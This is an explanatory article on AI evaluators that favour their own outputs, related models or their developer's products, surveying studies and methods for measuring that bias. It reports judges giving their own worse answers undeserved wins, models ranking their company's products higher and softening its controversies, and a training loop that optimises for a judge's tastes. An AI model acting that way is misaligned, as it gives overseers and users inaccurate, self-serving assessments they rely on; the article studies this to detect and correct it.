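# Algorithmic nepotism: when AI evaluators favour their own outputs, relatives and developers

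## What it means for an AI evaluator to favour its own

Algorithmic nepotism is the tendency of an AI evaluator to favour text it wrote, models related to it, or the company that built it. This matters in practice because large language models (LLMs) now grade other models' answers, select training data, screen job applications and recommend products. An LLM that scores, compares or ranks outputs in this way is a judge, and the research literature calls the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". A candidate is anything the judge evaluates, whether an answer, a whole model, a product or a method.

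"Nepotism" is a descriptive label, not a settled technical term. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses it differently, for résumé screeners that reward applicants for expressing trust in AI. Most researchers use narrower terms such as self-preference, family bias or provider bias. The distinctions matter because a judge can show one of these tendencies without the others.

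### How a language model judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models as judges. Many requests to a chatbot, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, have no answer key, and human ratings are slow and expensive, so the researchers gave a strong model written instructions and had it grade the answers. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives a score. Either format can include a reference solution, which helps a good deal where the judge is weak. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

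In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single scores avoid this, but they make small differences harder to see and tend to change with the judge.

A third format, now common, is the rubric, in which the judge checks an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. These may be as mechanical as "no commas" or as subjective as the tone of a reply to a patient. HealthBench, a test for medical chatbots, has 48,562 such criteria spread over 5,000 conversations. Some are negative, so a candidate loses points for meeting them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found favouritism even with criteria that a computer program could check.

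AI judges became common because they work reasonably well. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. But an agreement rate is an average over all candidates, so most of the disagreements could still favour the same one.

### Where the verdicts count

Public leaderboards are the most visible use of AI judges. AlpacaEval 2.0, with 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, with 500, both rank models by a judge's verdicts, and the margins can be small. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between neighbours in the top ten of one AlpacaEval 2.0 snapshot. Pombal and colleagues report that favouritism shifted HealthBench scores by up to 10 points, and a much smaller shift could reorder a leaderboard.

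Developers also use judges to train new models. The judge picks which of two answers the model should learn to prefer, or supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a score. Pombal and colleagues point to a feedback loop when a model judges its own training, which then optimises for the judge's preferences without necessarily improving the work. Bias in judges can therefore shape new models as well as misinform people who read leaderboards.

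Outside the AI industry, self-preference can affect individuals more personally. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) study a labour market where applicants use language models to polish their résumés and employers use them to screen those résumés. An applicant's chances could then depend on which writing tool they used.

### Whom a judge can favour

In the simplest case, self-preference, a judge chooses or scores its own output above others, whether or not the output deserves it. The literature has several names for this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* calls it "self-enhancement bias", a term that *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adopts while noting "egocentric bias" in earlier work. *Play Favorites* (2025) calls it "self-bias", and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls it "LLM narcissism". These psychological terms are best not taken too literally. Panickssery,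 Bowman and Feng (2024) state in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that they use "self" only in an empirical sense, meaning that the same model wrote and judged the text, often under quite different instructions. This implies nothing about whether the model has any notion of itself.

A judge shows family preference when it gives extra support to candidates made by models of the same series or developer, as when one size of Google's Gemma model favours the output of another. Awuni and colleagues isolate this preference by never showing a judge its own text, so any lean must be towards relatives. Pombal and colleagues observe that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or because one learned from another's output, so the boundaries between families are less sharp than product names suggest.

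That last route can link a judge to a candidate from a different company. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write answers to 30,000 prompts, trained a small model from another developer on those answers, and then had GPT-4o judge the small model. The small model picks up habits of style, format and wording from GPT-4o, and the judge may reward them. The researchers call this score inflation preference leakage, and they also use the term when the judge is only a relative or descendant of the model that wrote the training data. Such connections are hard for outsiders to see because developers seldom disclose what they trained on.

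A model may also show developer preference, which is extra support for the products, methods or reputation of the company that built it. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results would justify. Evidence on reputation is mixed. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies in comparatively favourable terms, but the study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google.

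Developer preference is easy to confuse with provider bias, the term *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses for a model's tendency to write certain companies' services into computer code. An apparent case of developer preference prompted the study. One of the researchers asked Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash to debug a program, and the model replaced a free speech-recognition tool with Google's paid one. But when the team tested seven models from several developers, most favoured Google and Amazon. DeepSeek-V2.5, from a Chinese company, used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs, which a preference for its own developer cannot explain.

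Finally, a judge may favour AI-written text over human-written text in general. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested for this in *AIs Favoring AIs* by having models choose between products, and between academic papers, that either a person or a language model had described. This bias overlaps with self-preference but is distinct from it. A résumé screener that prefers any AI-written prose would disadvantage applicants who write their own, while one that prefers only its own prose would also disadvantage applicants who used a different model.

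Researchers categorise these kinds of favouritism differently. Pombal and colleagues define self-preference bias as a judge's favouring of its own outputs, its model family or models trained on its data, while Awuni and colleagues treat family preference as a separate category. Anyone comparing figures from different papers has to check the definitions first.

### How the idea developed up to 2024

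In 2023, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from research on social cognition. They compared the win rates that AI judges gave six models with those given by human raters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also overrated some other models. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the researchers concluded that they could not determine whether the bias was real. They said the main obstacle was the difficulty of rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

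*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023; formally published in 2024) examined an older kind of automatic evaluator, which grades a text by how probable it is according to a language model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity uses the probabilities of the tokens in a finished text to summarise how well the model predicts that text, with a lower number meaning better prediction. If the model gave every token in the text a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and if it gave each one a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4.

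Evaluators such as BARTScore and GPTScore score a text by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens. Since a model tends to write what it finds probable, this method almost automatically favours the model's own text. Liu and colleagues tested 20 such evaluators, built on six series of models, on summaries of news articles. Scores were highest when the evaluator and the writer were the same model, particularly when the evaluator had no human-written summary for comparison. Self-preference did not explain all of the inflation, because some evaluators also gave higher scores to longer summaries.

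In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues tested judges that follow instructions, again with news summaries. They used the probability that the judge assigned to the token for each option instead of counting votes, so a choice at 0.95 weighs more than one at 0.55. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compared the same two summaries, one by each of them, and agreed about quality, the probabilities they gave to their own work would add up to 1. For every pair of judges in the study, the sum was greater than 1, which quality alone cannot explain. The paper is best known for linking this preference for their own work to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text.

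### One figure, several explanations

Suppose a judge compares its own answers to 100 questions with another model's, and picks its own 80 times. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the judge is biased, because we don't know how many of those 80 answers were better than the other model's.

Telling whether an evaluator's preference for its own output is deserved requires a reference verdict, an independent answer to which candidate is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable results: maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programs that either pass their tests or fail. Where no correct solution exists, the verdict has to come from human raters or unrelated models, which makes it somewhat less certain. The two human raters whose labels Awuni and colleagues retained agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

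The invented numbers below show three ways to arrive at the same 80.

| Explanation | Own answer is better | Judge picks it when better | Judge picks it when worse | Judge picks an equally bad stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | 80 of 100 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Judging error | 60 of 100 | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Favouritism | 60 of 100 | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

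In the first row, the judge is right. Chen and colleagues call this legitimate self-preference, and they found that it accounts for much of the self-preference of capable models.

In the other two rows, the judge picks its own answer 20 times when that answer is the worse one. Papers call this undeserved self-preference "harmful" or "illegitimate", but it may not be favouritism. A judge's bad answers are likely to be on questions it finds hard, and a judge that guesses will pick its own bad answer about half the time. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replace the judge's answer with a stand-in, another model's answer that is equally good or bad by the reference verdict. In the second row, the judge picks the stand-in just as often, so authorship made no difference. In the third, it picks the stand-in only 8 times. The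 other 12 picks, which neither quality nor general judging error explains, are self-preference bias. Real judges will usually show some mixture of all three patterns.

The 80 could also come from position bias, a judge's tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues showed Claude-v1 pairs of nearly identical answers, it picked the first one in 75% of cases, so a similar judge would score close to 80 if its own answer always came first. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins both times; otherwise the result is a tie. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that 55.4% of pairs changed winner when the order changed. Pure guessing would reverse about half of them, so a rate above 50% means that order is deciding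 some verdicts. Judging in both orders cancels this effect, but it also hides any real favouritism on the reversed pairs, because they are counted as ties.

Leaderboards turn verdicts of this kind into ratings, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each candidate *i* a strength *a<sub>i</sub>*, and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>j</sub>)</sup>). Fitting the strengths to many comparisons puts all candidates on one scale, even if some were never compared directly. Elo ratings use the same curve with different units. Eighty wins in a hundred correspond to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 1.39, or about 241 Elo points, in every row of the table above, so any favouritism in the verdicts carries over into the ratings. Awuni and colleagues, who use Bradley–Terry strength as a control for quality, therefore fitted it a second time without the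 comparisons in which a judge assessed outputs from its own family.

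## Measuring whether a judge favours its own answers more than they deserve

Correcting a rating for favouritism requires estimating how strong the favouritism is. Researchers have five main ways to do this for a single judge. The stricter measures rule out more of the innocent explanations for a high score, but they need more data and more assumptions, so the strictest isn't always the best choice.

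### The raw self-win rate

The self-win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues computed it for 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Using the same opponents matters because a judge that meets only weak ones will have a high self-win rate whether or not it is biased. The researchers showed every pair in both orders. If one order produced a tie and the other a winner, they kept the winner.

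The self-win rate measures bias only if the judge's answers are, on average, as good as its opponents', which is seldom true. Across the 11 judges, the rate correlated strongly with the share of tasks that the judge itself could solve. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.82 for factual questions and 0.77 for programming, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Differences in self-win rate between judges therefore largely reflect differences in ability.

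A judge can also be biased even when its self-win rate looks unremarkable. For example, a weak model whose answers deserve to win 10% of the time might pick them 50% of the time, five times as often as it should.

### Comparison with correct answers

When a task has an answer key, establishing the reference verdict takes little extra work. Wei-Lin Chen's group used mathematics problems from MATH500, factual questions from MMLU and programming tasks from MBPP+. To measure undeserved self-preference, they kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct. If both are correct, the key can't be used to pick a winner, and the judge may reasonably choose on style.

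On these questions they calculated how often the judge's own answer was correct when the judge picked it. For the largest Qwen and Llama models, this was about 97% and 95% on MATH500, and between 81% and 89% on the other two sets. They also counted how often the judge picked its own answer when that answer was wrong and the opponent's was right. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, well above its overall self-win rates of 55% and 52%.

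The two results are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's answer is the correct one on 95 of 100 questions, and the judge always picks itself. Then 95% of its self-picks are deserved, but it has also picked itself on all five questions it got wrong. A high share of deserved picks mainly shows that the model is good at the task, and is little evidence of how it treats an answer better than its own.

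Stronger models prefer their own answers more, and this preference is mostly justified. But they also tend to prefer their own answers more often when those answers are wrong, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU. The number of undeserved wins also depends on how often a judge's own answer is wrong. A judge whose answer is wrong in 5% of comparisons, and who picks it in 86% of those, gives itself about 4 undeserved wins per hundred comparisons. A judge whose answer is wrong in half of comparisons, and who picks it in 40% of those, gives itself 20.

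It is harder to say whether the 86% reflects favouritism. Strong models mostly fail hard questions, while weak models also fail easy ones, so the rates for strong and weak judges come from different sets of questions and aren't directly comparable. A judge's verdict also depends on its own answer. A model that calculated 12 when it solved a problem is likely to reach 12 again when it checks that problem, and will then reject a correct answer of 15 no matter who wrote the 12. Judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict picked their own wrong answers less often, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

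### Comparison with the verdicts of unrelated models

Most tasks given to judges have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used other models to supply the reference verdict. They combined the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of the three belongs to the same series as a judge under test, but the separation is incomplete because Google makes both Gemini and Gemma 2, which was among the judges, and DeepSeek made one of the reasoning models under test. They then subtracted the win rate these three models gave the judge's answers from the win rate the judge gave its own answers. They call this difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge the DBG score, and a positive score means that the judge rates its own answers too highly.

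One of their comparisons shows why the subtraction is necessary. On 500 requests from AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, and the three unrelated models gave them 54.5%. By the unrelated models' standard, Qwen rated its own answers 2.2 points too low and Llama rated its own 4.5 points too high. Without that standard, Qwen would seem to favour itself slightly, because it gave its own answers a higher win rate than Llama did.

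The mathematics behind the score uses the Bradley–Terry curve again, with σ(*z*) for the probability of winning at a gap of *z*. Suppose that a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a bias, and that the bias is zero for other models' answers. If δ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and the opponent's, and *b* is the bias, then:

- an unbiased judge picks the first answer with probability σ(δ);
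- the biased judge picks it with probability σ(δ + *b*);
- the DBG score is the average of σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ) over all questions.

For a small bias, this difference is roughly *b* × σ(δ) × (1 − σ(δ)). The multiplier is 0.25 when the two answers are evenly matched but only 0.07 when one deserves to win 92% of the time, so the same bias produces a much smaller DBG score in a lopsided contest. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave itself 93.0% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the unrelated models gave it 92.4%, a DBG score of 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from the same base model, gave itself 62.8%, while the unrelated models gave it 60.2%, a score of 2.6. If the quality gap were the same on every question, these scores would imply nearly equal biases on the underlying scale, about 0.09 and 0.11. Small scores also depend on very few verdicts, since 0.6 points is three questions out of 500.

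The method works only if the reference models' own biases are small or cancel out when averaged, and biases the models share do not cancel out. To check this, Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had people compare answers from a large and a small Llama model to 100 requests. The people gave the large model a win rate of 63%, and the three reference models gave it 66%. But the people and the reference models agreed on only 74% of individual requests, and with those win rates they would agree on 54% by chance. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Roytburg and colleagues reused the three reference models and measured kappas of 0.60 to 0.68 between them. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the reference models seem to agree with each other more than they agree with people.

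Using the DBG score, Zhi-Yuan Chen's group also reached a different conclusion about strong models, finding *less* bias in larger ones. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version had 2.1. The researchers suggest that larger models are better judges. If so, small models' scores partly reflect poor judging rather than bias.

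### What a measured bias consists of

Roytburg and colleagues split the gap between the win rate a judge gives itself and the win rate it deserves into two parts. They work with the probability that the judge assigns to its own answer, averaged over both orders. Three quantities are needed:

- **Acc** is the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer is better by the reference verdict. Despite the name, it describes the answers and not the accuracy of the judging.
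- **LSP**, for legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge gives its own answer when that answer is better.
- **ILSP**, for illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge gives its own answer when that answer is worse.

A judge's overall self-preference is the average of LSP and ILSP, weighted by how often each case occurs:

Self-preference = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP

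An unbiased and perfectly accurate judge would score exactly Acc. Subtracting Acc from both sides, and grouping the two terms that contain it, gives:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is unearned credit, which the judge gives its own answers when they are worse, and the second is unrecognised merit, which it withholds from them when they are better. Suppose a judge's answers deserve to win 70% of the time, so Acc is 0.7. The judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.5 when that answer is worse and 0.9 when it is better. The unearned credit is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the unrecognised merit is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the bias is 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08. The judge's overall self-preference is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, which is also 0.08 more than the 0.7 it deserves.

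The DBG score is a bias of this kind, calculated from votes instead of probabilities, and the formula shows two problems with it. The first is that opposite errors can cancel out. If the judge in the example had given its better answers a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.9, its bias would have been almost zero, even though it would still have given its worse answers a probability of 0.5.

The other problem is that a judge that guesses at random can appear biased. With LSP and ILSP both at 0.5, the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc, so the judge appears to favour its own answers when they are poor and to undervalue them when they are good. If its answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, guessing alone would give it a bias of 42 points, about what Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored.

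Roytburg and colleagues look only at ILSP, which avoids the cancellation but doesn't solve the problem of guessing. In the invented table of three explanations for a self-win rate of 80%, the judge that made ordinary errors and the judge that favoured its own answers both had an Acc of 0.6, an LSP of 1, an ILSP of 0.5 and a bias of 0.20. We can distinguish them only by using the stand-in answers.

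### Replacing the judge's answer with a stand-in

The stand-in test keeps the judge, the question and the opponent's answer the same, and changes only who wrote the losing answer.

1. Select the questions on which the judge's answer loses to an opponent's answer by the reference verdict.
2. Have the judge compare the two answers in both orders, and average the probability that it gives to its own.
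3. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lose to that opponent's answer. These are the stand-ins.
4. Put each stand-in where the judge's answer was and repeat the comparison. If there are several, average the results.
5. Subtract the stand-in result from the judge's result for its own answer. The average difference over all questions is the surplus.

A paired *t*-test then checks whether chance could explain the average difference, given how much the difference varies from question to question. The test is one-sided, so it can detect that a judge favours itself but not that it disfavours itself.

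On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers 42.7%, a surplus of 19.3 points. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% and other models' 35.2%, a surplus of 0.3 points. Both judges appeared to have a problem before this control. With it, Llama looks like a mediocre judge with no detectable preference for its own answers, while Qwen still favours its own by a wide margin.

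Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier lines of research in this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs. They conclude that only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeds the control. This figure matches the simple average of the reductions in their main table without the four rows for news summaries, and that average counts a negative surplus as a reduction of more than 100%. The surplus varies widely between judges and tasks, so dividing a particular judge's measured bias by ten would be a mistake. Of the table's 54 combinations of judge and task, 28 show a statistically significant surplus and 21 show a surplus of zero or less. The largest surplus is 23.3 points, for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU.

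The control also reverses the finding about size. The next table gives results for three Qwen2.5 judges comparing their own AlpacaEval answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The DBG scores come from Zhi-Yuan Chen's group, and the other two columns come from Roytburg and colleagues, who used the same answers and reference models.

| Judge | DBG score (points) | Probability given to own worse answers | Surplus over stand-ins (points) |
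|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 2.1 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2.6 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model has a very high DBG score but no surplus, as expected from a judge that guesses. The two larger models seldom pick their own answers when those are worse, but they do so more often than they pick equally bad answers by others. The pattern is similar on MMLU, where the surplus rises steadily from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 19.3 for the largest, and from −12.6 to 23.3 across the Llama judges. On MATH500, however, all four Llama judges have negative surpluses. Still, the surplus is better evidence that stronger models favour themselves than the self-win rate or the rate on wrong answers, because it accounts for how hard the questions were.

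The measurement depends on the stand-ins being as bad as the answers they replace. The reference verdict shows only that both lost to the same opponent, and one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. Roytburg and colleagues report that the win rates of judges and of their stand-ins correlate at 0.85, so the matching works fairly well on average.

For questions with an answer key, a judge may also favour a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake again. Authorship would then be irrelevant, and a stand-in with a different mistake would be a poor control. The researchers checked this by keeping only stand-ins that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Separately, they kept only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over the mathematics, programming and factual tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's surplus fell from about 13 points to 8 under either restriction, so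 a shared mistake may explain some of it but not all. Qwen2.5-32B's surplus stayed at 12 with the same wrong answers, but with the two closest models it fell to 4, which is no larger than its standard error. The surplus changed sign for four of the 11 judges under at least one restriction, though most of those four had surpluses close to zero to begin with. The test is reliable for large surpluses but much less so for small ones.

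A judge may also favour answers from stand-ins in its own family. If Qwen2.5-72B gives smaller Qwen models too much credit, the surplus will shrink and some real favouritism will look like ordinary error. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without relatives, and the average surplus changed by only about 0.3 points. This suggests that family preference doesn't lower the average surplus much, but the change could be larger for an individual judge. Someone auditing a single judge should exclude its relatives from the stand-ins and measure family preference separately.

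The strangest results are for news summaries, the task on which Panickssery and colleagues had found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred their own work. GPT-4's surplus was −17.8 points on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and −22.8 on articles from the BBC collection XSum, and GPT-3.5's results were similar. These figures could mean that both models are biased against their own summaries, but a mismatch in quality seems at least as likely. GPT-4's stand-ins came from newer models, Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, and a summary by one of these may be better than GPT-4's even if both lose to the same opponent. The reference verdicts came from GPT-5, which has the same developer as the judges. If GPT-5 were lenient towards GPT-4, it would mark GPT-4's summaries as losers only when they were clearly worse, but mark down other models' summaries for smaller faults, which would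 also push the surplus below zero. These results weaken the earlier evidence for self-preference in summarisation, but they don't establish that the models are biased against their own summaries.

Even when the surplus is measured well, the stand-in test can't show whether it comes from the judge recognising its own text or simply favouring text with low perplexity.

### Pairs of equal quality

A stand-in test needs enough losing answers, and a strong judge may not produce them. On MATH500, the main table has only 20 losing examples for Qwen2.5-72B. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of equally good answers, where merit gives the judge no reason to prefer either.

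They had 20 models answer 100 requests from AlpacaEval, and had GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro score all 2,000 answers for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, on a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers to the same request count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it. Their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375, so they count as equal.

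The judge then compares its own answer with each equal answer in both orders, and the researchers count how often it picks its own both times. For the baseline, the judge compares equal answers by two other models, one designated the target, and the researchers count how often it picks the target both times. The measured bias is the first rate minus the second.

The baseline is necessary because a choice counts only if the judge makes it in both orders, which makes 50% the wrong benchmark. A judge that always picks the first answer will never pick either its own answer or the target in both orders, so its bias is correctly zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to this, picking each in both orders 0.7% of the time.

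A bias of zero is no reason to trust such a judge, so Yang and colleagues add a competence check. Each judge compares 100 pairs of answers whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points, and has to pick the better answer at least 80% of the time. Seven of the 20 models failed, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 (55%) and Kimi-K2-Thinking (51%). It is hard to believe that two strong reasoning models can't recognise differences this large. The judges had to reply with a single letter and nothing else, which may suit such models badly, so a failed check can reflect the set-up as much as the judge. The threshold is also fairly arbitrary with 100 pairs. Gemma-3-27B passed with 81% and Gemma-3-12B failed with 78%, a difference well within chance.

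The next table gives the results for the 13 judges that passed. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Judge | Picks own answer both times | Baseline | Difference (points) | Competence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 22.6 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | 15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | 12.4 | 85% |
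| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | 10.0 | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | 9.0 | 86% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | 3.5 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | 2.4 | 82% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 31.4% | 35.7% | −4.3 | 85% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

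Yang and colleagues treat differences of up to 8 points in either direction as small. By that standard, six competent judges favour themselves, three are roughly neutral and four favour others. Among all 20 models, 17 have a statistically significant bias for or against their own answers. The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's bias and the quality of its answers, so the tendency of stronger models to favour themselves more doesn't appear in this test. A model's bias also can't be inferred from its developer, since DeepSeek-V3-0324 is close to neutral while its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, has the second-largest bias in the table. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions would need their own tests.

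The baseline does not remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intend it to subtract these as well as the effect of order. When the judge compares answers by two other models, either may be the target, so a taste for length helps the target as often as it hurts it and cancels out. The baseline is therefore about half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever its tastes. If a judge both likes long answers and writes them, the longer answer will usually be its own when it is compared with its equals, and its taste for length will count in full as self-preference. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may simply like answers that are fuller than the ones it writes.

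Having other judges compare the same pairs would help to settle this. If they also picked LongCat's answers in 74% of cases, the answers themselves would explain the rate. If the other judges picked those answers about as often as their own baselines predict, LongCat's judging would explain it.

### Whether the scorers are partial

In the equal-quality method, two models score answers to find pairs of equal quality, and their errors can bias the result. If they overrate a model's answers, they will pair those answers with better ones from other models. A fair judge would then often pick the other answer and seem biased against its own. If the scorers underrate a model's answers, a fair judge will seem to favour itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result could in principle arise because the scorers overrated its answers, and LongCat's because they underrated them.

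Yang and colleagues say they excluded the scorers' families from the judges under test, but the 20 models include two Gemma models from Google, which also makes Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the scorers. If Gemini overrated Gemma's answers, the Gemma judges would look less biased than they are. Both had clearly positive results, 15.2 and 18.1 points, so such overrating can't explain their apparent self-preference and may have reduced it.

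Ordinary disagreement between the scorers is probably a larger problem. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the width of the band that defines equality, and were within 0.25 of each other on only 48% of answers. Many "equal" pairs must therefore be somewhat unequal. These errors don't all average out, because when a usually strong model and a usually weak one receive the same noisy score, the strong model's answer is more likely to be better, and a fair judge will tend to pick it.

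Two checks offer some reassurance. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their sorting agreed with the scores on 79.8% of pairs, although the researchers had deliberately chosen close cases. Varying the width of the band from 0 to 0.75 points also made little difference. LongCat's bias stayed between 27 and 34 points and Claude's between −20 and −23. But every width was tested with the same two scorers, so this check can't reveal a preference they share. Detecting one would take human scores or a second pair of scorers from other developers.

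### Which measure suits which task

The right measure depends on the task and the question. The DBG score shows how far a judge inflates its own place on a leaderboard, because it captures the total error, including mistakes that have nothing to do with favouritism. Testing whether authorship makes a difference requires a control.

| Task or question | Measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, multiple choice | Correct answers, then stand-ins that reached the same wrong answer | A strong judge gives too few wrong answers to test |
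| Translations, summaries and advice, where one answer is usually better | Verdicts from people or several unrelated models, then stand-ins | Stand-ins may be better or worse than the answers they replace |
| Open-ended writing of similar quality | Equal-quality pairs, which other judges also compare | The scorers' tastes decide what counts as equal |
| Inflation of a judge's own win rate on a leaderboard | DBG score | Guessing looks like bias |

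The raw self-win rate isn't in the table because it isn't enough to answer either question. It helps when planning a test, since a judge that wins nearly all its comparisons will need many more questions to produce enough losses. Roytburg and colleagues measured a surplus of 9.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, but with only 29 losing examples it narrowly missed statistical significance. On MBPP+, with 107 examples, a surplus of 1.0 point for Llama-3.1-8B was significant.

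Having models score the answers can keep costs low. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimate that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. A sensible compromise is to have models score everything and people check a sample, drawn mainly from the close pairs and the judge's own answers, where scoring errors would do the most damage. Anyone comparing figures from different studies should check how each study counted self-preference. For Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers on MATH500, Wei-Lin Chen's group reports self-preference of 86%, while Roytburg and colleagues report 54.1%. At least part of the gap comes from the counting method. When a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 in both orders, Chen's group counts a whole vote and Roytburg and colleagues count 0.6.

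## Measuring whether a judge favours models related to it

Leaderboard organisers can stop a judge from scoring its own answers, but that doesn't remove every conflict of interest. GPT-5 could still grade GPT-oss-120B, which has the same developer, or another company's small model that was trained on GPT-5's output. Either model could score higher because it shares traits with the judge.

A test of family preference also has to leave out the judge's own answers, or it will mix a preference for relatives with a preference for the judge's own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions. Judges placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions closer to first than other judges did. But one of those two answers was the judge's own, and the figure for that answer alone was 1.22, so the study can't separate the two preferences.

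### The fully crossed test

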